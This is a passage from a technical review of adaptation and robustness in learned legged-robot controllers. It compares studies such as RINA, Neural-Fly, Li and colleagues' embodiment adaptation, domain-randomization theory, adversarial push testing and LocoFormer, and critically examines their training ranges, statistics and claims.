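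Campanaro and colleagues' policy also adapts, although it has no adaptation module. It receives a short history of joint position errors, in which a constant torque appears as a persistent error. The researchers describe the result as implicit adaptive behaviour. This supports Xie and colleagues' conclusion that dynamics randomization is "neither necessary nor sufficient" in some settings, since another kind of variation can replace it.

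Random torques do not cover every difference between simulation and reality. Campanaro and colleagues argue that rapidly changing torques imitate motor delays, but *HiLo* (2025), which applied the method to a humanoid, treats delay as something the method doesn't cover and adds a separate random lag to the joint targets.

In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha and colleagues (2025) extend the idea with torques that depend on the robot's state. They show mathematically that changing a simulator's parameters has the same effect as adding a pattern of torque to the joints, so ordinary randomization can produce only the patterns that the simulator's equations allow. They generate other patterns with a small neural network that receives new random weights in each episode. The weights are not trained, so training covers a wide variety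 of disturbances instead of a single approximation of reality.

They compared the three approaches on TOCABI, a 100 kg humanoid. All three controllers also have an encoder that summarizes recent movement, so the comparison is between kinds of training variation, not between adaptive and non-adaptive policies. These are success rates over 2,048 simulated runs:

| Training variation | Inside the randomized ranges | Ranges widened by 10% |
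|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 94.1% | 89.5% |
| Random torques, as in Campanaro and colleagues | 82.3% | 77.9% |
| State-dependent random torques | 99.7% | 98.4% |

The 10% widening is a mild test. Its friction range, 0.7 to 1.3 times normal, lies within the 0.6 to 1.4 on which the domain-randomized policy had trained, although Cha and colleagues describe it as well outside training. The plain random torques did worse than domain randomization here, unlike in Campanaro and colleagues' results on a quadruped.

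The policies differed more under changes that no randomized parameter described. Cha and colleagues added a spring to every joint in simulation and commanded a speed of 0.8 m/s. The domain-randomized policy did not move forward, the random-torque policy reached 0.06 m/s, and the state-dependent policy reached 0.36 m/s. But the domain-randomized policy had reached only 0.42 m/s without the springs, so it was already the weakest of the three. On a soft gym mat 6 cm thick, the real robot fell with every trained copy of the domain-randomized policy and some copies of the random-torque policy, but crossed the mat with every copy of the state-dependent policy.

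## RINA on the Go1 quadruped: off-centre loads and online refitting

The adaptation modules of RMA and GRAM stay fixed while the robot walks, so nothing corrects a wrong estimate. *RINA* (Youngquist and Zhang, 2025) instead refits a small set of numbers to measured errors during walking. Youngquist and Zhang applied it to a Unitree Go1 quadruped, collecting training data with loads at the centre of the robot's back and then testing the method with loads placed forward and to the left.

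### Fitting the torque error

RINA corrects the output of an existing controller, whole-body impulse control (WBIC). WBIC computes joint torques 500 times a second using a physical model of the robot that does not include a payload. Youngquist and Zhang calculate the torques that the robot's measured motion implies and subtract the torques that WBIC commanded. They use the difference, called the residual, to measure the load's effect. RINA predicts the next residual and subtracts it from WBIC's command, whereas CARO passes a similar difference to a learned policy.

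The prediction comes from a network Ψ, which takes the robot's current state and the previous torque command. Its output z is a list of 16 numbers, the values of 16 learned basis functions. A table of coefficients, M, mixes them into one predicted residual for each of the 12 motors:

z = Ψ(state, previous torque command)

torque sent = WBIC torque − zM

RINA calculates M from the last five time steps by least squares, which minimizes the total squared gap between predicted and measured residuals:

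M = (Z'Z)⁻¹Z'Y

Z has a row of 16 basis values for each step, Y has a row of 12 measured residuals for each step, and the prime means transpose. With one basis function and one joint, M is the sum of z × y divided by the sum of z². If the basis values are 1, 2, 2, 1 and 1, and the residuals are 0.6, 1.0, 1.0, 0.4 and 0.5 N m, then M is 5.5 / 11, or 0.5. If the next basis value is 1.6, RINA subtracts 0.5 × 1.6, or 0.8 N m.

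While the robot walks, RINA updates only the 192 coefficients in M and keeps the network Ψ and the WBIC controller fixed. This is a far smaller test-time update than retraining a network. RINA refits the coefficients 100 times a second, blends each new solution with the old one to avoid jerky torques, and caps their overall size.

The printed formula does not work with these settings because Z has five rows and 16 columns, so Z'Z is a 16-by-16 matrix of rank at most five and has no inverse. Infinitely many choices of M would fit the five steps, and the implementation needs a way to select one, perhaps by adding a small constant to the diagonal of Z'Z. With that fix, each newly fitted prediction is a weighted combination of the last five measured residuals. Five steps last only 10 milliseconds, so M probably carries recent torque errors forward rather than identifying the payload.

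### Twelve minutes of walking with centred loads

Youngquist and Zhang trained Ψ on 12 minutes of data from the real robot. An operator drove it over flat concrete with 0, 5 and 10 lb (0, 2.3 and 4.5 kg) near its centre of mass, plus 3.3 lb of mounting hardware. Each training update uses data from a single load. It fits M to one batch, then uses that M to predict another batch and adjusts Ψ to reduce the error. Ψ therefore learns functions that work well once M is refitted.

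Another network, the discriminator, learns to predict the load from Ψ's output, and training penalizes Ψ when the prediction is correct. This pushes information about the load out of Ψ and into M. Otherwise Ψ could memorize the three training loads, and refitting M would help little with a new load.

This design could plausibly extend to new masses because the same basis functions, with larger coefficients, could represent a heavier load. If the robot's motion stays the same, doubling a rigid load doubles its contribution to the equations of motion. An off-centre load also tips the body, but M has separate coefficients for each motor, so RINA can increase the correction at the front legs and reduce it at the back.

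### Tests with loads forward and to the left

The off-centre tests used loads of 5 and 7.5 lb, placed 3 inches forward, 1.5 inches to the left, or both forward and left. The 7.5 lb load lies between two training loads, so it is interpolation in mass, and only the placement was new.

The table gives the average error in the robot's linear velocity, in m/s. The fixed network has the same architecture as RINA's but predicts the residual directly, without refitting. The first two rows average the published results for individual loads.

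| Test | WBIC alone | Fixed network | RINA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors, three centred training loads | 0.108 | 0.125 | 0.098 |
| Indoors, six off-centre loads | 0.124 | 0.131 | 0.101 |
| Indoors, published average | 0.119 | 0.130 | 0.101 |
| Outdoors, published average | 0.114 | 0.105 | 0.079 |

RINA's error hardly changed when the load moved off-centre, while WBIC's rose, so RINA's advantage over WBIC grew from 9% with the training loads to 18% with the new placements. Each indoor result comes from about a minute of driving by a human operator, and Youngquist and Zhang do not report how much results varied between runs. But RINA had the lowest error in all nine indoor conditions, a result with about a 1 in 20,000 chance if the three methods were equally good.

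The fixed network is a weak comparison. It did worse than no correction indoors even with the training loads, so its errors with off-centre loads don't show a failure to extrapolate. It receives only a single state and torque command, so it had little from which to infer the load.

Outdoors, the robot walked straight across dirt, grass and gravel, all absent from the training data, with loads of 5 and 7.5 lb placed centrally, forward or to the left. WBIC failed during data collection in three of the six load settings and the fixed network in two, while RINA never failed. In two settings, WBIC's failures left no data from gravel, where errors were largest, so the table probably understates RINA's lead over WBIC. On grass, clumps caught the robot's feet and made it lurch sideways, and RINA corrected this faster than the other methods. RINA fits the residual whatever its cause, so it can respond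 to snagged feet as well as payloads.

Youngquist and Zhang left out off-centre loads of 10 lb because every method, including RINA, failed with them. This may be because the load falls unevenly on the legs. If the front and rear feet are 38 cm apart, a load 3 inches forward of centre puts roughly 70% of its weight on the front legs.

| Load and position | Weight on the front legs |
|---|---|
| 10 lb, centred (heaviest in training) | 5.0 lb |
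| 5 lb, forward | 3.5 lb |
| 7.5 lb, forward | 5.3 lb |
| 10 lb, forward | 7.0 lb |

By this measure, the 7.5 lb load was just outside the training range, and the 10 lb load that caused the failures was 40% beyond it. The calculation ignores tipping during each step and does not cover the loads to the left. Weak motors are a less likely cause of the failures, because the robot carried about 6 kg including the mounting hardware, half of what RMA's A1 carried. However, an off-centre load strains some legs more than others.

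The study tested no load heavier than its training maximum, whereas the 12 kg test on the A1 and the 9 kg test on the Go2 both exceeded theirs. It also has no teacher-student baseline, so Youngquist and Zhang do not test their argument that policies trained with privileged information work only in conditions they encountered in training. The results show that refitting improved WBIC, but not whether it works better than an adaptation module.

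### Refitting past a training bound

RINA's experiments don't test adaptation beyond the training range, but an earlier drone study did. In *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds* (2022), O'Connell, Shi and colleagues, like RINA, combined learned basis functions, refitted coefficients and a discriminator, and used 12 minutes of data. They trained in steady winds of up to 6.1 m/s and flew in winds of up to 12.1 m/s. Since drag grows roughly with the square of the wind speed, a hovering drone would face about four times as much force at the higher speed.

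They compared Neural-Fly with a version that refits its estimate without learned basis functions, and with INDI, a controller that estimates the air's force directly from recent measurements. These are mean position errors in a figure-of-eight flight:

| Wind speed | INDI | Refitting without learned functions | Neural-Fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 m/s (inside the range) | 5.9 cm | 5.7 cm | 3.7 cm |
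| 8.5 m/s (past the bound) | 8.2 cm | 6.9 cm | 5.3 cm |
| 12.1 m/s (past the bound) | 10.1 cm | 11.2 cm | 8.7 cm |

Neural-Fly's learned functions still helped at twice the training wind speed, but its advantage over INDI fell from 37% inside the training range to 14%. This supports the idea that refitting coefficients can extend a learned model beyond its training range. But drones don't make and break contact with the ground, which is a major source of sudden changes for legged robots.

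Coefficients can also be refitted without any training data. Zhou, Zhang and Tzoumas (2025), in *Adaptive Legged Locomotion via Online Learning for Model Predictive Control*, replaced the learned functions with 50 randomly generated ones, so their method has no training range to exceed. They used it to correct a predictive controller, which plans foot forces by simulating the next 0.6 seconds of movement with a simple model of the robot. In tests on a simulated Go2, they applied downward forces of up to "12g" (the weight of 12 kg).

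On flat ground with the 8 kg weight, the average position error was 11.9 cm without correction and 4.3 cm with refitting. With the 12 kg weight, the uncorrected controller failed and the refitted one had an error of 5.7 cm. A simpler method, which estimates one constant correction at each step, did nearly as well, with errors of 4.6 and 6.2 cm. Much of a payload's effect on flat ground is therefore a steady force that a controller can estimate without basis functions. RINA's experiments did not include a constant-correction baseline.

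Zhou and colleagues report that their method, although it has no training range, may still fail with forces above the weight of 4 kg on rough ground, or with 8 kg on a floor where friction changes. They attribute these failures to unexpected contacts and sudden changes in where the feet land. A model fitted to the last few moments helps little when the next contact is different.

On real hardware, an off-centre load has exceeded a training bound in mass. Wang, Lyu and Wang (2025), in *Dynamic Adaptive Legged Locomotion Policy via Decoupling Reaction Force Control and Gait*, placed loads 7 cm to one side of a Go2's centre. Their controller recalculates the foot forces about 500 times a second while a learned policy handles the leg movements. They compared it with a policy trained with −1 to 3 kg of added mass, in ten trials at each load:

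| Off-centre load | Domain-randomized policy | Controller with online force planning |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 kg (inside the mass range) | 100% | 100% |
| 5 kg (past the bound) | 0% | 100% |
| 7.5 kg (past the bound) | 0% | 100% |

The learned part of the successful controller was trained without any variation in mass, so the controller's tolerance of heavy loads came mainly from the online calculation. The randomized policy survived a 2.5 kg load but drifted sideways. It had no adaptation module, so this experiment does not show how a teacher-student policy would have performed.

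### Payload policies trained on wide ranges

Another way to handle heavy or moving loads is to train with them. Two learned controllers from 2025 were trained this way, one for the Go1 and the other for the Go2.

The Go1 controller combines two policies. The first learns to walk without a payload. The second then learns to adjust the first policy's joint targets, using an estimate of the force at each foot. It earns reward when the feet push harder than the combined weight of robot and load while the body is too low. In simulation, the robot carried four balls in a tray, each with a random mass of up to 2.5 kg that changed every four seconds, for a total of up to 10 kg. The hardware tests also went up to 10 kg. No test exceeded that total, except that the real robot's tray was about 250 g heavier.

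But random draws rarely approach that limit. Four independent, uniform masses add up to more than 9 kg only about once in 940 draws, so about four of the 4,096 simulated robots would carry that much at any moment. The 10 kg test was therefore inside the training range, but at an edge that training rarely sampled. The comparison policy had a movement-history encoder and was trained with 0 to 10 kg added to the body. On simulated stairs with heavy loads it stopped moving, while the two-policy controller kept walking. On flat ground both followed speed commands about equally well, but the two-policy controller kept the body closer to its intended height.

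In *Beyond Robustness* (2025), Chang, Nai and colleagues trained a Go2 to carry a cube that slides freely on a plate. A network estimates the cube's position, velocity, mass and friction from the robot's recent movement and passes these estimates to the policy.

| Property | Training range | Simulated tests | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 0.001 to 8 kg | 7 kg | 2, 4 and 6 kg standing, 4 kg walking |
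| Friction with the plate | 0.001 to 0.2 | 0.01 and 0.02 | Not reported |
| Type of load | Sliding cube | Sliding load | Rolling lead ball |

All the tested masses were inside the training range. In simulation, the controller followed speed commands better than a policy trained with the same moving loads but no information about them. It showed no clear advantage on a 26° slope. A third policy had a teacher that received the load's properties, but no separate estimator. It fell on rough ground.

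The rolling ball was an unmodelled change, though perhaps a mild one. On a plate tilted by 10°, a solid ball rolls downhill with the same acceleration as a cube sliding with a friction coefficient of about 0.05, which is well inside the training range. The two loads behave differently when they move uphill or the plate is nearly level, because friction slows a cube to a stop while a ball keeps rolling. The robot crossed a soft step with the 4 kg ball and stayed standing when Chang and colleagues dropped balls onto its tray, but they do not report how many trials succeeded.

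## Locked joints, guarantees and adversarial search inside the training range

Engineers can widen a training range to cover the loads and damage they expect, but adaptation can fail even inside that range, where it should be most reliable. One adaptive quadruped failed half its trials with a payload well inside the range of masses it had trained on. In a separate study, researchers searched for small disturbances that topple robots running trained controllers, and found them even for a controller trained against random pushes of the same strength.

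### The Go2 with restricted joints and added mass

In *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (August 2026), Li, Ai and colleagues built a controller for the Unitree Go2 that estimates how far each joint can move and how much the trunk weighs. The policy receives a description of the body that lists the trunk's mass and each joint's limits, torque and other properties. This description is correct in simulation. On the real robot, an adaptation module uses the last 20 control steps (0.4 seconds) to estimate the parts that can change.

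The module outputs physical quantities, an approach that did poorly as a baseline in RMA's simulations. Here it worked about as well as a version that outputs a latent vector, and both came close to an oracle policy in simulation. The most accurate estimates came from histories of about 50 steps, but Li and colleagues chose 20 for efficiency. The module learned from 147 million steps of simulated walking by 36 differently altered versions of the robot. These are the published training ranges:

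| Parameter | Training range |
|---|---|
| Joint-limit scale | 0 to 0.5 |
| Change in trunk mass | −3 to +7 kg |
| Motor strength, joint stiffness and damping | 50% to 150% of normal |
| Ground friction | 0.05 to 2.0 |
| Pushes | Up to 1 m/s |

On a real 15.7 kg Go2, the researchers restricted all three joints of the front right leg in software, which drove a joint back strongly whenever it left its allowed range. For payloads they placed one or two 2.5 kg battery packs on the trunk. The robot had to walk forward on flat ground, and a trial failed if it fell or if any joint moved faster than 15 radians per second. Li and colleagues published scores scaled to the best result, which convert to the following figures over ten trials per condition:

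| Condition | Success without adaptation | Success with adaptation | Time to failure without | Time to failure with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint range scaled to 0.3 | 20% | 80% | 5 s | 13 s |
| Joint range scaled to 0.1 | 0% | 30% | 2 s | 4 s |
| 2.5 kg payload | 30% | 70% | 6 s | 12 s |
| 5 kg payload | 0% | 50% | 4 s | 10 s |

The adaptive controller did better in every condition. If adaptation made no difference, gaps as wide as those at a scale of 0.3 and with 5 kg would occur by chance less than 2% of the time, and gaps as wide as those in the other two conditions about 10% of the time.

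The payload results are less impressive. The adaptive controller failed three times in ten with 2.5 kg and five times in ten with 5 kg, although both loads lie well inside the range of −3 to +7 kg. If the 36 training bodies formed an evenly spaced grid of six masses and six joint scales, 5 kg was one of the masses in the module's data. However, Li and colleagues report no hardware trials with an unmodified robot, so some failures may come from general differences between simulation and reality.

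The comparison without adaptation has the same weakness as switching off RMA's module. It uses the same policy but gives it the description of an undamaged, unloaded Go2, so the policy acts on false information when the robot is damaged or loaded. This baseline succeeded in 30% of trials with a 2.5 kg load, whereas the plain randomized policy tested by Wang, Lyu and Wang carried an off-centre 2.5 kg load on a Go2 in all ten trials. Comparing against a plain randomized policy might therefore have shown a considerably smaller benefit from adaptation.

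In *Online Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Li, Ai and colleagues compare their method with an end-to-end baseline modelled on LocoFormer, a controller whose tests include locked and cut legs absent from its training. Their method beat this baseline in simulation, but they left the baseline out of the hardware trials. On the project page, they state that the adaptive policy matches an oracle in both simulation and the real world. The published hardware results include no oracle, so they don't support the real-world part of that claim.

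### Whether the locked joints were inside the range

The published range for the joint-limit scale, 0 to 0.5, has two possible readings. It could be the share of normal movement that remains, so that 0 means a rigid joint, or the share that the simulator removes, so that 0 means an undamaged joint. The choice decides which hardware tests were interpolation:

| Meaning of "0 to 0.5" | Joint movement in training | Restricted-leg tests | Payload tests |
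|---|---|---|---|
| Share that remains | 0% to 50% of normal | Inside the range | Joints outside the range, mass inside |
| Share removed | 50% to 100% of normal | Past the bound | Inside the range |

In the tests, the scale clearly means the share of a joint's range that remains. Li and colleagues describe the 0.3 setting as 0.3 of the nominal range, and an undamaged joint has a scale of 1.0 in their simulations. The training range uses the same term, which suggests the same meaning. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025), an earlier paper by members of the same team, also supports this reading. It multiplied knee ranges by 0.2, 0.6 or 1.0 in simulation, where 1.0 was normal. Its real Go2 walked with a limp when one rear knee had 20% of its normal range, although a caption describes the same restriction as a reduction "by 20%".

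But this reading leaves the undamaged robot outside its own training range, which would be odd. Li and colleagues used a training schedule that widens the ranges as the policy improves. *Multi-Embodiment Locomotion at Scale with extreme Embodiment Randomization* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2025) describes this kind of schedule. It starts from each robot's normal parameters and increases the variation as the robot succeeds, so the final range would usually still include the undamaged robot. Removing 0% to 50% of the movement would fit such a schedule.

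The wording makes "share that remains" the more likely reading, but the published descriptions are ambiguous, and confirming it would require a check of the training code. Taken literally, either reading puts one of the two sets of hardware tests outside the listed range on some parameter. The policy may have trained with undamaged joints early in the schedule, but the module's data came from bodies spread across the final ranges.

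The abstract's phrase "a fully locked leg" overstates the tests. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* lists joint limits for a simulated quadruped partly based on the Go2. With those limits, scaling the joint range by 0.3 leaves the front thigh about 87 degrees of movement and the knee 32 degrees, and scaling it by 0.1 leaves 29 and 11 degrees. The tested robot coped well at 0.3, keeping the restricted leg on the ground as a crutch and swinging the other front leg forward. At 0.1, the test closest to a locked leg, it failed seven trials in ten.

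### What the theory guarantees

Hardware trials measure the reliability of one robot in a few conditions. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, instead proved limits on how much a policy can lose by training on randomized simulations rather than on the real system. They treat the simulator as a set of possible systems, each with its own physical parameters, and study the policy with the highest average reward across the set. The loss on the real system is:

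gap = V*(real system) − V(policy, real system)

V* is the total reward that the best policy for that system would earn over H time steps, and V is what the randomized policy earns. The gap between them cannot exceed H. If the gap grows in proportion to H, the policy loses a fixed amount at every step, however long it runs. If it grows only with √H, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

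Chen and colleagues assume that the real system belongs to the simulated set. They also assume that training has found the best possible policy for the average, and that this policy can use the whole history of the episode. With D as the number of steps needed on average to get from any state to any other, they proved the following growth rates, ignoring smaller factors:

| Simulated systems | Growth of the worst gap |
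|---|---|
| A finite number, all clearly distinguishable, D limited | (log H)³ |
| A finite number, some nearly identical, D limited | √H |
| Continuous ranges, reward changes smoothly near the real system, D limited | √H |
| D unlimited | Can reach H |
| A very large set where reward does not change smoothly | Can reach H |

The √H results depend on the policy having memory. Without it, a policy cannot work out which system it is in, so in the worst case it keeps losing reward at a constant rate. This is a formal argument for adaptation, but only among systems in the training set. Chen and colleagues also proved that no policy can guarantee a better rate than √H when some systems are nearly identical.

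Their proof also shows why a good average is a weak promise about any one system. Suppose there are M simulated systems and some comparison policy loses at most C on each. Its total loss is at most M × C. The randomized policy has the best average, so its total loss is no larger:

gap₁ + gap₂ + … + gap_M ≤ M × C

No gap is negative, so the gap on the real system is at most M × C. All of the loss could fall on a single system. With 100 systems worth 100 points each, a policy that loses 2 points on every system loses 200 in total, while a policy that loses all 100 points on one system and 1 point on each of the others loses 199. Training for the best average would prefer the second policy, although it fails completely on one system.

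With continuous ranges, the bound is divided by the chance of drawing a system close to the real one, which replaces the number of systems M. If "close" means within a band covering a tenth of each of five independent ranges, that chance is one in 100,000, so the bound is 100,000 times looser. Each extra parameter with the same band makes it ten times looser. Wider ranges are more likely to include the real robot, but they also weaken the guarantee for that robot.

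*Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) studies a way to limit this drawback. The designer records data from the real system and fits the randomization to it, which concentrates training on physics close to the recorded system's. This helps less if the robot will meet loads or floors that are missing from the data.

The bounds are also too loose to certify a particular robot. With 36 systems, as in Li and colleagues' data, D = 10 time steps and any constant factors set to 1, the √H bound falls below the trivial limit H only after about 100 million time steps, which is more than three weeks of continuous walking at 50 time steps a second.

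Two further assumptions fit legged robots poorly. The limit on D means that the policy can always recover from a bad state, which Chen and colleagues illustrate with a mechanical arm that returns to any position in constant time. A quadruped that can't get up after a fall breaks this assumption, and it may fall before it has identified the problem. The theory also assumes that the system stays fixed for a whole episode, so it doesn't cover a joint that locks or a load added halfway through a walk.

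If the real system is not in the simulated set, none of the bounds apply. Giving the policy memory does not change this, because training has optimized its responses only to histories that the simulated systems can produce. The robot may still walk, as the A1 did with RMA while carrying 12 kg, but the theory gives no reason to expect it.

A policy trained with domain randomization can still break a safety limit when the simulated systems are very close to the real one. *SPiDR* (2025) constructs an example with a limit on accumulated cost, which could stand for collisions or other damage. Every simulated system is arbitrarily close to the real one, yet domain randomization always selects the more rewarding of two actions, which breaks the limit on the real system. Only the other action is safe there. A small simulator error is enough to cause this because the policy operates near the limit.

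### Searching for small disturbances that cause falls

*Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trained an adversary to make a simulated ANYmal fall, to find rare failures that an average can hide. The adversary receives the same observations as the robot's controller and applies small disturbances that vary over time. It earns more reward the sooner the robot fails, and extra reward for tilting and shaking the body or overloading the motors. The study limited the size of the disturbances and how fast they could change, so that they resembled what robots meet in the field.

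They first attacked a simple blind controller trained without random pushes. The robot walked at 0.4 m/s on flat ground, and the adversary could push its body with up to 100 N along each axis. Four standard tests, with random pushes under the same limit, caused no falls in 1,000 trials, which puts the failure rate under random pushes below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. That bound does not cover the worst sequence of pushes, and the adversary succeeded every time.

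People also had trouble finding the weakness. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the same simulated robot with joysticks, by pushing it and changing its steering commands. Only three succeeded, and the robot walked for an average of 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds, respectively, before they toppled it. An adversary with limits similar to the volunteers' on what it could observe and how fast it could act toppled it in 1.38 seconds.

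The second target was the controller from *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, which ran on ANYmals in the DARPA underground competition and rarely fails in the field. It uses a recurrent network, so it has the kind of memory on which Chen and colleagues' bounds depend. The adversary could use three kinds of disturbance:

| Disturbance | Limit |
|---|---|
| Change to the commanded velocity | 0.5 m/s, and 0.5 radians per second when turning |
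| Error in the robot's estimate of its orientation | 3° |
| Force on each foot | 15 N along each axis |

A force of 15 N is about 3% of the weight of a 50 kg robot. None of the three kinds of disturbance caused a fall when the adversary used it alone, but any two together did.

The researchers repeated the attack on a real ANYmal on flat ground, using only commands and orientation errors because they could not reproduce the simulated forces. The robot lost its balance when the errors reached 3° but not when they stayed within 2°, as in simulation. Its normal estimation errors reached almost 3° on a flat indoor floor. An error of ordinary size could therefore make the robot lose its balance if it followed a bad pattern and coincided with bad commands, though the adversary had to search for that pattern.

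It is unclear whether all these disturbances lay inside the controller's training ranges. A simulated experiment by Shi and colleagues with another controller came closer to staying inside its training range. They trained the controller with random pushes of up to 100 N that changed five times a second. It survived stronger pushes than a controller trained without them, but an adversary limited to 100 N still toppled it. The adversary's pushes were no stronger than those allowed in training, but they may have changed more often.

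### Why random training misses them

A range of push strengths describes each push separately, but a fall can depend on the order and timing of several pushes. The adversary that competed with the volunteers could act five times a second, so it made about seven choices in 1.38 seconds. If a fall required seven pushes in a row, each from a particular eighth of all directions, random pushes would produce that sequence about once in two million attempts. A 20-second run contains about 100 pushes, so about one run in 20,000 would include the sequence.

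Unlike this illustration, the real attacks also respond to the robot's posture, but the consequence is similar. A thousand random trials would probably never produce the sequence. In training, the sequence would cause so few falls that avoiding them would barely change the average reward, so a policy could gain more from walking slightly better in all other cases. Chen and colleagues' average can still be excellent because it weights each simulated case by how often it occurs.

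Reward can also be a poor predictor of falls. Shi and colleagues trained an adversary only to reduce the robot's reward, a common form of adversarial training. It made the robot follow commands badly and use more torque, but it didn't cause falls.

### Retraining against the adversary

Once the adversary finds a damaging sequence, training can include it much more often. Shi and colleagues continued training the competition controller with a 5% chance of facing the adversary instead of the usual random disturbances. They kept the share small because the adversary makes robots fall so easily that a large share would make the controller too cautious.

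A new adversary then failed to topple the robot, both in simulation and on hardware, even with orientation errors of up to 5°. The added robustness had little effect on normal walking. Across four simulated terrains, the average error in following commanded speed changed by at most 0.008 m/s, and average joint torque rose by at most 0.42 N m.

The retrained robot also coped with disturbances on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where the original controller quickly lost its balance. The mattress result is slight evidence that practising recovery helps on ground the simulator did not model. In GRAM, adversarial training also helped outside its training range.

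Retraining removes only the weaknesses that the adversary finds. Shi and colleagues demonstrated this with a simple controller trained with pushes only from the front and back, within 45° of the direction of travel. The first adversary toppled the robot by pushing it to the left. After retraining, the controller resisted those pushes, but a second adversary found that it was still weak against pushes to the right. Each adversary tends to settle on a single strategy, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot guarantee finding every weakness. They also did not attack the controller's 208 terrain measurements, which may offer other ways to make the robot fall.

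The problem is not specific to learned controllers. In simulation, the same method toppled a Unitree A1 running a conventional predictive controller.

A separate adaptation module may be vulnerable to disturbances that keep changing, though Shi and colleagues did not attack a controller that has one. The limits they set for attacks on the competition controller allowed an orientation error to swing from one extreme to the other in 0.4 seconds. Li and colleagues' module needs about that long to settle after a change, so its estimate could stay out of date if a disturbance varied this quickly. A module that was accurate for a steady 5 kg load could then give poor estimates, even if no disturbance exceeded its training range.

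## LocoFormer: locked knees, stilts and cut legs after training on simulated robots of many shapes

Most of the controllers described so far learned to walk in one robot's body, sometimes with altered joints or loads, and used two seconds of movement history or less. In *LocoFormer*, from the robotics company Skild AI, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained one policy on about 100,000 simulated robots of different shapes and gave it a memory of up to 18 seconds that carries over when the robot falls. Their real quadrupeds walked with a locked knee, on stilts and with the lower legs cut off, and the paper states that none of these conditions occurred in training. The company's publicity made a broader claim, "We built a robot brain that nothing can stop" (quoted in Tangermann, *New AI Can Control a Robot Even If Its Legs Get Chainsawed*).

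### Generated bodies

A program builds the simulated robots, which have two or four legs ending in feet or wheels. It varies the order of the joints, their limits, the PD controller's stiffness and damping gains, the masses and the centre of mass. None of the robots copies a commercial model. The policy receives no description of the body it controls, so it has to infer the shape from how the robot moves. Its output covers a fixed list of joints long enough for most legged robots, and each robot uses only the entries that match its motors.

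Training on simulated robots of many shapes applies domain randomization to the body. *H-Zero* (2025), which pretrains controllers for humanoids, also describes generated bodies as a form of domain randomization and notes that refining them takes considerable expert knowledge. Liu and colleagues list their hand-built generator as a limitation of their method for a similar reason.

### Memory across falls

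The policy is a Transformer, a network that can refer back to any stored step of its history. It reads the history in blocks of 128 steps, and each layer also uses the previous block's output from the layer below. In a six-layer network, information can therefore travel back through six earlier blocks:

128 × (6 + 1) = 896 steps, or about 18 seconds at 50 steps per second

During training, a robot makes several attempts in the same body, and the memory persists from one attempt to the next. The policy maximizes the reward summed over all of them:

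J = E[ Σᵢ Σₜ γ^(t + Hᵢ₋₁) r(i, t) ]

i counts the attempts, t counts the steps within an attempt, r is the reward and Hᵢ₋₁ is the number of steps already used in earlier attempts. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less. Because the sum covers all attempts, the policy can benefit from a fall if the information raises its reward in every later attempt, which would not be possible if training treated each attempt separately. Training therefore favours using early attempts to find out what the body can do.

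RL² used the same idea in 2016 but proved hard to train. LocoFormer differs in its network, its far larger set of training tasks and its computing power, which Liu and colleagues put at 500 times that used for a single-robot policy.

### Ten unfamiliar robots in simulation

Liu and colleagues tested LocoFormer on simulated versions of ten existing robots. Each robot ran in 1,000 environments, on rough ground and with stronger randomization. The score is the average distance covered towards a random goal, scaled from 0 to 1. The recurrent network trained in the same way as LocoFormer. The short-memory policy received the robot's true shape but could use only 64 steps of history, about 1.3 seconds. Each specialist trained on the robot it was tested on.

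| Robot | LocoFormer, no prior adaptation | LocoFormer, after 5 seconds | Recurrent network | Short memory, told the shape | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1 (humanoid) | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Unitree H1 (humanoid) | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Fourier GR1 (humanoid) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| TRON1 (biped, no ankles) | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
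| Berkeley Humanoid | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Unitree A1 (quadruped) | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Spot (quadruped) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| ANYmal C (quadruped) | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| TRON1 with wheels | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Go2 with wheels | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Average | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

LocoFormer came close to the specialists without training on these robots. Its comparison with the short-memory policy does not isolate the effect of long memory, because the two policies also receive different inputs. About four fifths of the short-memory policy's deficit came from three robots, the two versions of TRON1 and the Berkeley Humanoid. On the other seven it averaged 0.92 against LocoFormer's 0.96, so about a second of history and a correct description of the body were nearly enough for most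 robots.

The recurrent network scored below 0.1 on four of the five bipeds. It can in principle carry information for as long as a Transformer can, so it probably failed because it was hard to train, as with the recurrent policies in the 2018 benchmark. The published comparison does not include a LocoFormer trained the same way but limited to half a second of history, which would be a fairer test of memory.

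Unfamiliar robots may also fall within the training range, since a generator that produces many humanoids may well produce one similar to the H1. Liu and colleagues identify two exceptions. The Berkeley Humanoid has two hip joints set at an angle, while generated bipeds have at most one, and the G1's joint axes have an offset that the generator cannot produce. Despite these unmodelled changes, LocoFormer scored 0.98 on the Berkeley Humanoid and 0.96 on the G1. The changes are small, though, and the short-memory policy also scored 0.94 on the G1.

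### Randomization at twice the training width

A second simulated test goes more clearly beyond the training ranges. Liu and colleagues doubled the randomization ranges, placed generated robots on rough ground and measured how long they stayed upright in 50,000 six-second runs per setting. For all four body types, robots stayed upright longer when they had more time to adapt beforehand. In a related graph for the same ranges, adaptation brought 15.4% more robots above a reward of 6.

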